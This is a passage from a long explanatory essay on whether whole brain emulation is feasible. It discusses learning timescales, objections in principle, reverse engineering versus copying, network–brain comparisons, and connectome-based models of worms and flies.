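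The physics in this argument is right. A molecule takes roughly x²/6D to diffuse a distance x, where D is its diffusion coefficient, about 240 square micrometres per second for dopamine in brain tissue. Dopamine could cross a synapse in under a microsecond, but it would need about 70 milliseconds to diffuse 10 micrometres and 7 seconds to diffuse 100. Slow chemistry can't carry out the steps of a quick decision, but it can determine how the fast parts behave during that decision, as hunger, fear and sleepiness all do. The argument therefore supports holding slow chemistry constant over a second or two, but not leaving it out of a copy meant to run for a day.

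### The rules of learning

Learning is the hardest case. It involves changes over very different lengths of time, and the slower ones depend on more molecular machinery.

| Time | What changes | What a copy without it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Any activity at all |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use | Normal responses to repeated input |
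| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength more lastingly | New memories and habits |
| Hours to days | Cells make new proteins, and sleep consolidates memories | Memories that last |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Rewiring through long practice |

A copy with frozen synapses has only what is listed in the top row of the table and, usually, the second. If the rest of the model were good, such a copy could probably recognise faces, speak, recall what the original knew and use skills the original had practised. It could also keep a phone number in mind for a while, since ongoing activity can hold information without lasting change in synapses. But once new information dropped out of that activity, the copy would lose it for good.

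The closest human comparison to a frozen copy is Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides to surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation, but within minutes he forgot having had it. He still got better over several days at tracing a star seen only in a mirror, because other parts of his brain could learn. A frozen copy would not improve even at that task. Its owner could restart it repeatedly from the same state, which might be useful for short jobs, but it would never become more experienced.

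*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay mainly about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, suggests that a copy without slow dynamics might be accurate for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes. Those figures are guesses, and the real limit would depend on the task. A commenter makes the more useful point that a snapshot of the cortex might reveal what an animal knows but wouldn't help much to explain how it works out something new.

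To model learning, a researcher needs a rule for how each synapse changes. In a common textbook rule, a synapse strengthens if its input spike arrives shortly before the receiving cell fires and weakens if the spike arrives shortly after. Rules like this fit the laboratory experiments they came from, in which researchers stimulate cells in set patterns, but it is unknown whether they hold in a brain during normal activity. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found that in the mouse hippocampus a single prolonged electrical event in the dendrites can strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after it. A point neuron has no dendrites in which such an event could occur, so models may need this detail to reproduce learning, even if they seem able to reproduce firing without it.

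Measurement is a further obstacle. Microscopes can follow a small sample of synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but they show little of the molecular detail. Methods that map all the synapses in a piece of tissue destroy it, so they capture each synapse only once. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but without the effects of sleep, hormones or experience.

Errors in a learning rule also accumulate. If a faulty rule made a synapse grow by just 0.1% an hour more than it should, the synapse would be twice as strong as intended after 29 days. Real neurons have mechanisms that keep their overall activity within bounds, and a copy that included them might correct some of the mistakes made in scanning it. But those mechanisms are slow, molecular and poorly understood.

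### Drugs, genes and brain damage

Medical evidence seems to support the view that slow processes need more molecular detail than fast ones. Antidepressants such as SSRIs change how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories. Losing sleep also disrupts memory, partly by interfering with protein synthesis. Hormones and stress affect what people learn. A difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, has been linked to differences in cognitive style. Yet some patients can still think and talk after losing large pieces of brain to injury or surgery.

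This suggests that a brain's moment-to-moment activity is robust but the rules by which it changes are delicate. If so, a copy with slightly wrong rules would resemble a person after long-term use of some drug, recognisably the same but with altered moods, learning and personality. With worse errors, it might drift into states that no living brain can enter.

The prediction is plausible, but the evidence doesn't separate fast processes from slow ones so neatly. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition within minutes, so they act on moment-to-moment activity as well as on memory. An anaesthetic can stop thought in under a minute. The more important difference is probably that a drug acts on the same kind of molecule all over the brain, while an injury removes tissue in one place and leaves the rest working normally.

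The drug evidence shows that some of a model's parameters have to be right, but the brain's sensitivity to a molecule does not mean that the model has to contain the molecule. A benzodiazepine, for example, makes certain inhibitory channels open more often, and a point-neuron model could represent much of that by strengthening its inhibitory synapses.

How accurate the details must be depends on the purpose of the copy. Both common versions of COMT occur in healthy people, and pooled studies have found that the gene has a small effect or no effect on cognitive test results. Either version would therefore do for a generic human brain, but someone copying a particular person would want that person's version of COMT and of a great many other genes.

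### Replacing what is left out

Defenders of simpler models answer that the structure that matters is at a middle scale, roughly that of neurons and their interactions. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that this has some force, since simulating every protein and lipid would be much harder than the task requires. But it asks how a model neuron could include all the functional effects of, for instance, changes in the shape of the cell's membrane. Even if membrane shape does not matter, the same question applies to the density of proteins on the cell's surface, or the state of its genes, which over hours can alter how the cell responds within milliseconds. A modeller who leaves out these details still needs some way to capture their effects.

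In many cases there is a way, which is to fit a few numbers to their effects. Let x stand for the quantities that the model keeps, z for those it omits, and I for the inputs:

dx/dt = f(x, z, I),  dz/dt = g(x, z, I)

If z settles almost immediately whenever x changes, the modeller can write z as a function of x and stop tracking it. If z barely changes while the copy runs, the modeller can treat it as a constant, which is why a copy can probably ignore gene expression for the time it takes to say one sentence. z is harder to leave out when it changes during the run and depends on what happened earlier. A short summary of z still works if z affects x through only one or two slow quantities, as in the zebrafish. It fails if each of a cell's thousands of synapses has its own chemical history and that history determines how the synapse will change next.

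The fit also needs examples from the full range of conditions that the copy will meet. This is already feasible for dendrites. The deep network in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* performed well on inputs very different from those in its training. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes another trained network that reproduces how NMDA receptors amplify inputs arriving close together. Both networks were imitating simulations, which could generate as many examples as needed. Nobody has a trustworthy simulation of a synapse over a month, so those examples would have to come from living tissue, with different hormones, drugs and amounts of sleep.

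*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises another problem with using machine learning to fill the gaps. A component trained to learn as well as real neurons might not learn in the same way, so the copy could behave like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually turn into something else. The objection is serious if the aim is to copy a person or to be sure that the result has human values, but it matters much less if the aim is only to build a machine that can do what humans do.

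### Doubts in principle

Some people think that no amount of detail would be enough, because a brain does something that no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose argued for this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He started from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. If a system F captured everything a mathematician could prove, a mathematician who knew that F was sound could still see that this statement is true, which F can't prove. Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding isn't computation. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it depends on quantum events in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

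The usual reply is that the mathematician would have to know that F is sound. If your reasoning were equivalent to some enormous program, you might be unable to identify that program or show that it never errs (and human mathematicians do err). Quantum effects alone wouldn't make the brain impossible to simulate, since a computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, however slowly. Penrose's argument requires new physics that no computer could simulate. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in microtubules would break down in far less than a trillionth of a second, much too soon to affect a spike. Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions, but they haven't shown that a brain uses such states to think.

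Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that nobody can write equations good enough for a computer to emulate the brain, because it is a complex system whose behaviour depends on context and whose rules change over time. Their argument may well hold for predicting exactly what a person will do next year. But an emulation only needs to behave as the original might have, and it needs equations for the brain's parts rather than for the whole. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a neuron is a complex system too, and the question would again be whether fitted summaries of neurons work.

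Their earlier predictions have not held up well. In a 2019 paper they argued that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue, and hence to pass the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of that test with five-minute conversations, and the judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This result shows that a machine can learn behaviour for which nobody has written down the equations, though it doesn't show that a brain can be emulated.

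These doubts about what a copy could do are separate from doubts about whether it would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and thought that a simulated mind would likewise not be conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer running a perfect model of a brain would have almost no consciousness. Neither view implies that the copy would behave differently. It would still say that it was in pain, because the simulated neurons controlling its speech would do what the originals did.

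*Everything and More*, a philosophy paper on the prospects of emulation, describes the hope of emulation as making a functional isomorph of a brain, which is a system with the same functional organisation. By hypothesis, this system would have all of the original's psychological features. One can accept that hypothesis for memory and skill but reject it for conscious experience. If the copy's experience were different or missing, an employer might never notice, but a person who hoped to survive as the copy would have good reason to care.

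## The case for rebuilding what the brain does without copying its structure

Some people think the essential part of a brain is its algorithm, the procedure by which it turns what it senses and remembers into what it does. On this view, biological wiring is one way to carry out the procedure, and someone who had it could run it on other hardware. This approach is level 1 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list.

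### Marr's three levels

This view's vocabulary comes from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who distinguished three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same system, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's levels mostly differ in how small a part they represent.

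Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, discuss a convenient example, the circuit in a computer chip that adds numbers. At Marr's computational level, it takes two numbers and produces their sum. At the algorithmic level, it can work through binary digits from right to left. If a column contains the digits a and b, and c is carried in from the previous column, then

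a + b + c = 2c′ + s

where s is the digit to write down and c′ is the digit to carry. At the implementation level, transistors switch on and off. Beads on a wire could carry out the same algorithm, and a machine that counted up from the first number one step at a time would get the same sums by a different one.

A machine that matches human abilities has to solve the same problems as a brain, but it only has to solve them in a similar way if it is meant to think as humans do. For example, any algorithm that adds correctly is enough for getting sums right, but a machine meant to make the same mistakes as a schoolchild, such as forgetting to carry, needs the child's algorithm.

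### Birds and aeroplanes

Supporters of this view like to point out that aeroplanes fly without feathers. A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward, while an aeroplane leaves the pushing to an engine. In both cases, the lift L depends on the density of the air ρ, the speed v, the wing area S and a coefficient C, which is set by the wing's shape and angle:

L = ½ρv²SC

A wing of any material will work if these quantities are right. The Wright brothers measured lift in a home-made wind tunnel in 1901. They learned something about steering from watching birds, but they did not need to copy a bird's anatomy.

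The comparison with flight shows that a function can be separated from the structure that evolved to perform it. But the Wrights could specify what they wanted, and nobody can do that for a brain. The comparison with mechanical hearts has the same weakness. AI developers rely instead on task scores, which measure whether a system succeeds but don't show how to build one.

An aeroplane also does only a small part of what a bird does. It can't land on a twig, find its own food or lay eggs, but its buyers only wanted transport. Whether a machine has replaced what a brain does likewise depends on which abilities are required. The comparison doesn't help someone who wants to copy a particular person, since aeroplanes don't copy individual birds.

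There are two ways to rebuild what the brain does without copying its structure. One is to understand the brain's algorithms and reimplement them. The other is to train an artificial network until it performs the task, without working out how the brain does it.

### Uploading with reverse engineering

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, argues that even copying a particular person requires understanding how the brain works. Both he and his opponents would start by mapping a human connectome and collecting as much other data as possible. His opponents would then measure how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, and simulate them all. Their code would be a huge list of neurons, properties and connections. Byrnes would instead work out the brain's learning algorithms, go back for any data the scan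 had missed, and write a program with variables named "value function" or "prediction error". The scan would still supply what the person had learned, as a mass of numbers that nobody could read.

Byrnes associates the opposing view with the economist Robin Hanson. In a passage Byrnes quotes from *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that evolution made the brain's signals robust, so they should be largely isolated from the rest of a cell's chemistry. He notes that this is true of eyes and ears, which is why artificial ones work. Byrnes answers with cases in which signals take routes that a modeller might never think to measure.

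One case is how a mother rat releases milk. About 9,000 of her neurons make the hormone oxytocin, and each normally fires one to three times a second, out of step with the others. While her pups suckle, all of them fire a burst of 50 to 150 spikes every five minutes or so. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions link the cells, and it took researchers decades to explain what synchronises them. Rossoni, Feng and colleagues (2008), in *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network*, reproduced the bursts with a model that works like this:

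1. Suckling makes stores of oxytocin in the neurons' dendrites available for release.
2. A dendrite releases some when its cell fires two spikes less than 50 ms apart, which is rare at normal firing rates.
3. The oxytocin lowers the firing threshold of cells with dendrites in the same bundle, so they fire faster and release more.
4. Once the stores are large enough, a chance flurry of spikes in a few cells spreads to all of them.
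5. The burst depletes the stores, and chemicals called endocannabinoids suppress the cells' inputs, so the next burst is minutes away.

With 48 model neurons in 12 bundles, bursts came about every four minutes, close to the rate in rats. The model also reproduced some odd experimental results. Extra excitation can stop the bursts, because it drains the stores, and an inhibitory chemical can start them. (According to the review *Beyond lactation*, researchers have recorded these neurons and the milk pressure together only in anaesthetised rats.)

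Byrnes points out that anyone who only wants the function can simply write "release a pulse every few minutes during suckling". The researchers who worked up from the cells needed decades, even though they knew what they were trying to explain. But the model by Rossoni and colleagues uses point neurons with a few additions, so very little detail was enough once someone knew which details mattered. Byrnes's shortcut would also get the odd results wrong, because it doesn't explain why an inhibitory chemical should start a burst.

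Another of his cases involves a much longer delay. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, gave rats their first taste of saccharin and injected them with a nauseating drug 1 to 20 hours later. The rats learned to avoid saccharin when the gap was up to 8 hours, but not when it was 20. Gaps of 1 to 3 hours produced a more durable aversion than gaps of 4 to 8. In the insular cortex, the new taste activated more of an enzyme called CaMKII, which stayed activated for about three hours. Blocking the enzyme 25 minutes after the rats tasted saccharin weakened the aversion, but blocking it after four hours had no effect.

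Byrnes adds that no aversion forms if the nausea comes within seconds or minutes, but this experiment doesn't show that, because its shortest gap was an hour. His conclusion depends only on the long gaps. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense. A modeller could probably represent the trace with one or two slowly decaying numbers, as with the zebrafish astrocytes, but someone would first have to suspect that a taste from five hours ago still mattered.

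The remaining examples are more briefly told:

- synapses in the thalamus that join three neurons rather than two
- changes in gene expression that permanently alter a neuron's behaviour
- astrocytes whose daily rhythms influence when an animal is active
- receptors that set off chains of reactions with almost any effect, over almost any length of time
- the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons nobody has managed to copy in full
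- a crustacean stomach circuit of about thirty neurons, which researchers still can't fully explain after decades of work on its connectome

The crustacean example also counts against Byrnes's own plan, though he takes it from a book and says he hasn't checked it. If researchers have been unable to explain thirty neurons for that long, reverse engineering a human brain does not look easy either.

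Byrnes also compares how much work the two approaches take. Copying means measuring some number of different components, and reverse engineering means explaining some number of different functional parts. He suspects the two numbers are about equal, because the brain has so many peculiar components, though people tend to assume there are far fewer components than functional parts. He puts the number of functional parts at a few thousand at most, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify everything in the body. But a limit on genes constrains the number of components just as much. The more important difference is that a laboratory can automate the measurement of a neuron's responses, while nobody knows how to automate working out what a circuit is for.

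In the best objection under the post, a commenter asked how anyone would know that a high-level copy was accurate, since it could lack some subtle behaviour that its designers had left out of their abstraction. This is a disadvantage of reverse engineering, because a rewritten brain has only the functions that somebody understood. Byrnes replied, in effect, that a simulation is hard to check too. If the simulation doesn't match the data and its builders don't know what gene expression is for, they can't tell whether leaving out gene expression was the mistake.

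### Neuroscience applied to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would explain a system whose workings are already known, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed how its 3,510 main transistors connect. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the activity as if it came from a brain.

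| Method | What it found | The trouble with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has one physical type |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | 186 that stopped only one of the games from starting | They perform basic operations and have no special link to that game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness on screen | Some strong relationships | The transistors in question don't directly control brightness |
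| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms resembling a brain's | The rhythms are by-products |
| Inferring influence from timing | Some true influences between modules | It missed others, such as that of the accumulator on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The clock and the read-write signal | It didn't reveal how the chip processes information |

None of these methods revealed what an electrical engineering student learns, which is that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using registers and an adder. They failed even with complete, noise-free data on a system far simpler than a brain.

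The study is evidence against any plan that expects enough data to lead to understanding. It counts less against starting with a guess about what a circuit does, as Byrnes does. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. They also used only three games and ran no code designed to isolate a single operation, so better-designed experiments might have revealed more.

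The same study is encouraging for copying, because the wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough for a simulation that runs the games. But making this copy required some understanding of how such circuits work. The photographs didn't show one layer of the chip, and people had to infer the missing 1,018 transistors, more than a fifth of the total, from the layout of the circuit. Nobody could yet fill a gap of that size in a brain scan with the same confidence.

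### Are brain cells simpler than brains?

Hanson, in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, offers a way to decide between copying and designing. To design a human-level AI, one has to find algorithms that can replace nearly everything useful a brain does. To copy a brain, one only has to model what brain cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change state and send signals out. Copying also requires scans and computers, but simpler cells would need less detailed scans and smaller computers. So the question is mainly whether brain cells are simpler to model than whole brains. (A brain can't be simpler than its own cells, but the simplest adequate substitute for a brain could be simpler than the simplest adequate model of a cell.)

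If cells are simpler, emulation should be easier. Designed AI would have to reproduce a long list of separate abilities, and progress would be slow. Hanson also expects that in that case advanced AIs would keep something like language, friendship and law, because these are useful.

If brains are simpler, someone will find a compact design for intelligence before cell models are good enough, and the resulting AIs might lack most of what is distinctive about humans. Evolution would also have produced a needlessly complicated form of intelligence that it could not simplify without breaking.

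Hanson bets that cells are simpler, mainly because cells in the first stages of sight and hearing do fairly simple things for the brain. Byrnes's examples suggest that these cases were favourable to Hanson's view. Hanson also argued that artificial systems had managed only a small range of tasks, but that argument is weaker now that one model can write code, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

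This doesn't establish that intelligence is simple, because a simple procedure can produce something very complicated. The program that trains a large network is fairly short, but the trained network contains billions of numbers that nobody chose and hardly anyone can interpret. Hanson assumed that builders must understand a brain well enough to write a replacement. With training, they only need enough data and a procedure that can learn to do what the brain does.

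### Networks trained on the same tasks

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using training to copy brains too. A large record of a system's behavior in many situations indirectly encodes the structure that produced it, and a network trained on that record may recover some of that structure. The commenter proposed filling a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, then training a network to control a simulated mouse until the simulated mouse behaved like the real one. A second network would then learn to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans.

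The obvious worry, as with the diary, is that many different mechanisms could produce the same record. Researchers have studied, for vision and language, how much a network's workings come to resemble a brain's when both can do the same task.

In vision, the early results were encouraging. According to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, the approach took off a year after the 2012 success of AlexNet, a network for recognising objects. Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in such networks responded to images much as neurons do in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. To test this, researchers show the same images to the monkey and the network. They take the activities a₁ to aₙ of the units in one layer and look for weights that predict a neuron's firing rate r:

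r ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Then they check the prediction on new images. A network trained only to classify objects did better than one trained on the neural recordings themselves, as if the task had pushed the network and the brain towards similar solutions. (For simpler tissue such as the retina, networks fitted directly to recordings work well.)

Linsley and colleagues report that networks became better models of the inferotemporal cortex only until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition test. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks more accurate than that have tended to be worse models. In a separate comparison of hundreds of networks, a superhuman one from 2023 matched the neurons no better than a small one from 2019.

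Part of the reason seems to be that more accurate networks use different clues from people. When people marked the parts of images they thought important for recognising an object, the parts that more accurate networks relied on matched these less closely, and sometimes included backgrounds or watermarks. Training networks to use the parts people had marked also made them better at predicting the neurons' responses, but this required data about how people see as well as the task itself.

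In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) still describe task-trained networks as the most predictive models of the primate visual cortex, but also as biologically implausible. Each stage of their own model learns from a local signal.

The reported figure is higher for language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the strongest models explained close to 100% of the explainable variance in the brain's responses to sentences. Explainable variance excludes whatever looks like noise in the measurements. Some of the measurements were brain scans in which each point averages over a very large number of neurons, so a near-perfect score doesn't test most of what individual cells do.

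The scores also overstate the resemblance for another reason. With thousands of adjustable weights, almost any rich enough set of signals will predict something. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites evidence that even untrained models resemble brain activity to some extent, though training improves the match. Several studies have found that larger models predict brain activity better, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which this advantage shrank or reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same size. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) notes that earlier work on scaling had not examined why size helps.

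Larger models also predict human reading times less well, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* One plausible explanation is that a model trained on far more text than any person reads can predict more of the words than a person can.

A more direct test is to reduce the likeness on purpose. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers retrained the language model BERT so that it no longer predicted brain activity well in people reading *Harry Potter*. The match fell significantly for six participants, but BERT's ability to fill in missing words, which is its form of language modelling, did not change significantly. Other language skills might still have suffered. But if a model can lose much of its likeness to a brain and still fill in the words, a simulated mouse could behave perfectly while working very little like a mouse's brain. Its makers would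 have to compare it with neural recordings to find out.

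## Whether a wiring diagram is enough: worms and flies

Testing whether a model works like the animal it imitates requires both a wiring diagram and recordings from living animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are the best animals for this test, because researchers have nearly complete connectomes of both and have studied their behaviour for decades. If the essential structure is enough, a fairly simple model built on one of these maps should behave like the animal, but if fine detail matters, the model should fail in ways that the missing detail explains. So far, simple models have reproduced a few fly behaviours surprisingly well but have done rather badly for the worm, even though it has far fewer neurons.

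### Why wiring may not determine activity

Suppose that a connectome gave the exact strength of every connection in a brain. (Real connectomes give the number of synapses, which is only a rough guide to strength.) In a simple model, each neuron i has an activity rᵢ that changes as follows:

τ · drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + φ(gᵢ · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼrⱼ − θᵢ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and φ is a curve that converts input into activity. The wiring supplies W, but each neuron still has two unknown numbers: a gain gᵢ, which sets how strongly it responds to input, and a threshold θᵢ. FlyWire, which mapped an adult female fly's brain, lists 139,255 neurons, so a model of that brain has about 280,000 unknowns, and more if the time constant τ also varies between cells.

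Even one of these numbers can change what a circuit does. Suppose a neuron excites itself with a strength of 1, its threshold is zero and φ is a straight line with a slope of 1. After a brief input, its activity dies away with a time constant of τ/(1 − g), where g is the gain. If τ is 20 ms, the time constant is 200 ms at a gain of 0.9 and 2 seconds at a gain of 0.99. At a gain of exactly 1, the activity never dies away. No wiring diagram would show the difference between a gain of 0.9 and a gain of 1, but it determines whether the neuron retains an input for less than a second or indefinitely.

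Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder examined the problem in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004) by modelling the pyloric network, part of the crustacean stomach circuit that Byrnes mentions. Three kinds of neuron in this network fire in a fixed order. The model had three neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six variants of each neuron, with different ion channels, and five or six strengths for each synapse, making 20,250,000 versions of the circuit. About a fifth produced the right sort of rhythm, and 452,516 (2.2% of all versions) also matched the timing measured in lobsters. Some of the matching versions had very different channels and synapses from one another, which biologists call degeneracy.

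Degeneracy makes it easier to copy a generic lobster, since any of the 452,516 matching versions would do, but harder to copy a particular one, because circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions can differ in others. When Marder's laboratory later warmed the same circuit in crabs, the rhythms were similar at normal temperatures but broke down in different ways in different animals once it got hot enough. Even for a generic lobster, nearly 98% of the versions tested failed to match, so the values can't be chosen arbitrarily.

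In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested how far recordings of neural activity can narrow down the parameters that a wiring diagram leaves unknown. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", as a stand-in for a brain. A "student" network had the same connections but had to learn the other parameters. The shared wiring often did little to make the student's activity resemble the teacher's. But when they also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could usually predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons. A student without the connectome could match the recorded neurons and still get the others wrong. The number of recordings needed depended mainly on the number of independent patterns in the activity, rather than the number of neurons in the network.

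This is encouraging, because a large brain might need only a manageable number of recordings. But it helped that the teacher and student obeyed the same kind of equation. If real neurons also influence each other by routes missing from W, no choice of gains and thresholds will fully make up for the omission.

### Why the worm is still unsolved

An essay in Asterisk (2025), by someone working on a worm simulation, recounts the long history of such attempts. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and a first model of its crawling followed in 1991. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head, but it had used machine learning to find parameters that produced this response. The open-source project OpenWorm started in about 2011. David Dalrymple, the davidad of the uploading plan discussed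 earlier, began a separate attempt and wrote that year that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave up in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025.

The essay's main explanation is missing data. Electron microscopes show where a worm's synapses are but not how strong they are or how a cell's membrane stores charge. For decades, researchers could measure these properties only by placing electrodes on individual cells, about three at a time. White's map was also pieced together from five worms, and the same neuron can differ between animals. The author expects that fast microscopes and calcium sensors, used on thousands of worms, will now supply the missing data.

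The worm is probably harder to model than you'd expect from its small size. Most of its neurons don't fire spikes, so their exact voltages matter more than they would in a cell whose output is roughly all-or-nothing. The 302 neurons also fall into 118 classes, an average of fewer than three cells per class. If a modeller gets one cell wrong, there are few similar cells to average out the error.

A bigger difficulty is that some of the worm's signals don't follow the wiring. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues measured how signals spread. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when calcium enters them, then activated neurons in the head one at a time and watched which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, including whether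 each effect was excitatory or inhibitory and how quickly it came.

The results differed from what a model based on anatomy predicted. To find out why, Randi and his co-authors repeated the experiment on mutants that can't release the contents of dense-core vesicles, the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides. Some of the signals disappeared. Many of these had passed between two neurons with no synapse between them, but one neuron made a neuropeptide and the other had a receptor for it. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did.

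This weakens the argument that everything fast in a brain must be electrical. A neuropeptide with a third of dopamine's diffusion coefficient would take about a fifth of a second to travel 10 micrometres, which is far enough to reach other neurons in a worm's head. Larger brains also have many cells within 10 micrometres of one another. The atlas is limited because calcium changes more slowly than voltage, the experimenters held the worms still, and a response may have passed through several neurons. None of these limits explains why the mutants lost signals that normal worms had.

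Models of the worm have still improved. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which combines compartment models of 136 neurons with a soft body in a simulated fluid. They adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as real worms do. But the model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons. Matching correlations is also an easier test than matching the atlas, since two neurons' activity can rise and fall together only because a third neuron drives both.

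### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The best-known fly model deals with the 280,000 unknowns by ignoring almost all of them. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a network of more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the simple kind described at the start. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that every neuron got the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. The strength of each connection came from a single formula:

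Wᵢⱼ = c · sⱼ · nᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The sign sⱼ is +1 if neuron j appears to use acetylcholine, which usually excites other neurons in the fly's brain, and −1 if it appears to use GABA or glutamate, which usually inhibit them. The constant c is the same for the whole brain, and the modellers found it by trial and error.

Surprisingly, this worked for several circuits. When Shiu and his co-authors activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to those tastes and which ones a fly needs in order to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the team confirmed this by activating neurons with light in living flies. The model accurately described how different tastes interact. In a separate test, activating touch-sensitive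 neurons in the model switched on the small circuit a fly uses to clean its antennae.

Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the model predicted the motor behaviour of a simulated fly with 95% accuracy. This can't be quite right, because the 2024 model had no body and predicted only which neurons would fire. A single percentage would also be hard to interpret. If only 10 of 100 neurons respond to sugar, a model that predicts that none will respond is still 90% accurate. The experiments with light are more convincing, because they show that activating a particular cell has the predicted effect.

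This crude model probably succeeded partly because the tests were favourable. Feeding and grooming are largely innate, and the relevant pathways from sense organ to muscle are short. The researchers mostly asked which neurons would respond, not exactly when. The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, so no background activity interferes with the signal. A real fly's brain is always active, and hunger, which the model leaves out, makes a fly extend its proboscis for sugar more readily.

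Another part of the answer may be that the fly's circuits interfere with each other less than its wiring suggests. Most neurons in the fly's brain are only a few connections apart. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a mathematical analysis that treats neurons as adding up their inputs linearly, found that small, independent groups of neurons best account for the dynamics, and that stimulating one group has little effect outside it. If that is right, a model can predict taste responses correctly even if it is wrong about most of the brain. But the analysis depends on the wiring, and according to the paper, researchers still need to check it by stimulating real neurons.

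People have asked for a worm emulation that does everything a worm does, while Shiu and colleagues set out to model only a handful of pathways in a fly. Their results therefore don't show that a fly is easier to emulate than a worm. According to Asterisk, the fly model can predict how particular groups of neurons behave but can't reproduce the working of the whole brain, and it can't learn because its connections are fixed.

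### Training the missing numbers

Another way to deal with the unknowns is to guess what a circuit is for and train the network to do it. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome determined which of 64 cell types connect to which, and with how many synapses. The modellers assumed that all cells of a type share the same properties, which left only 734 free parameters for about 45,000 neurons. They trained these parameters until the network could detect motion in film clips, without training it on recordings from neurons.

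The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, the model cells corresponding to the fly's known motion detectors came to respond most strongly to movement in particular directions. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions with different starting values, and those that detected motion better tended to match the real motion detectors more closely.

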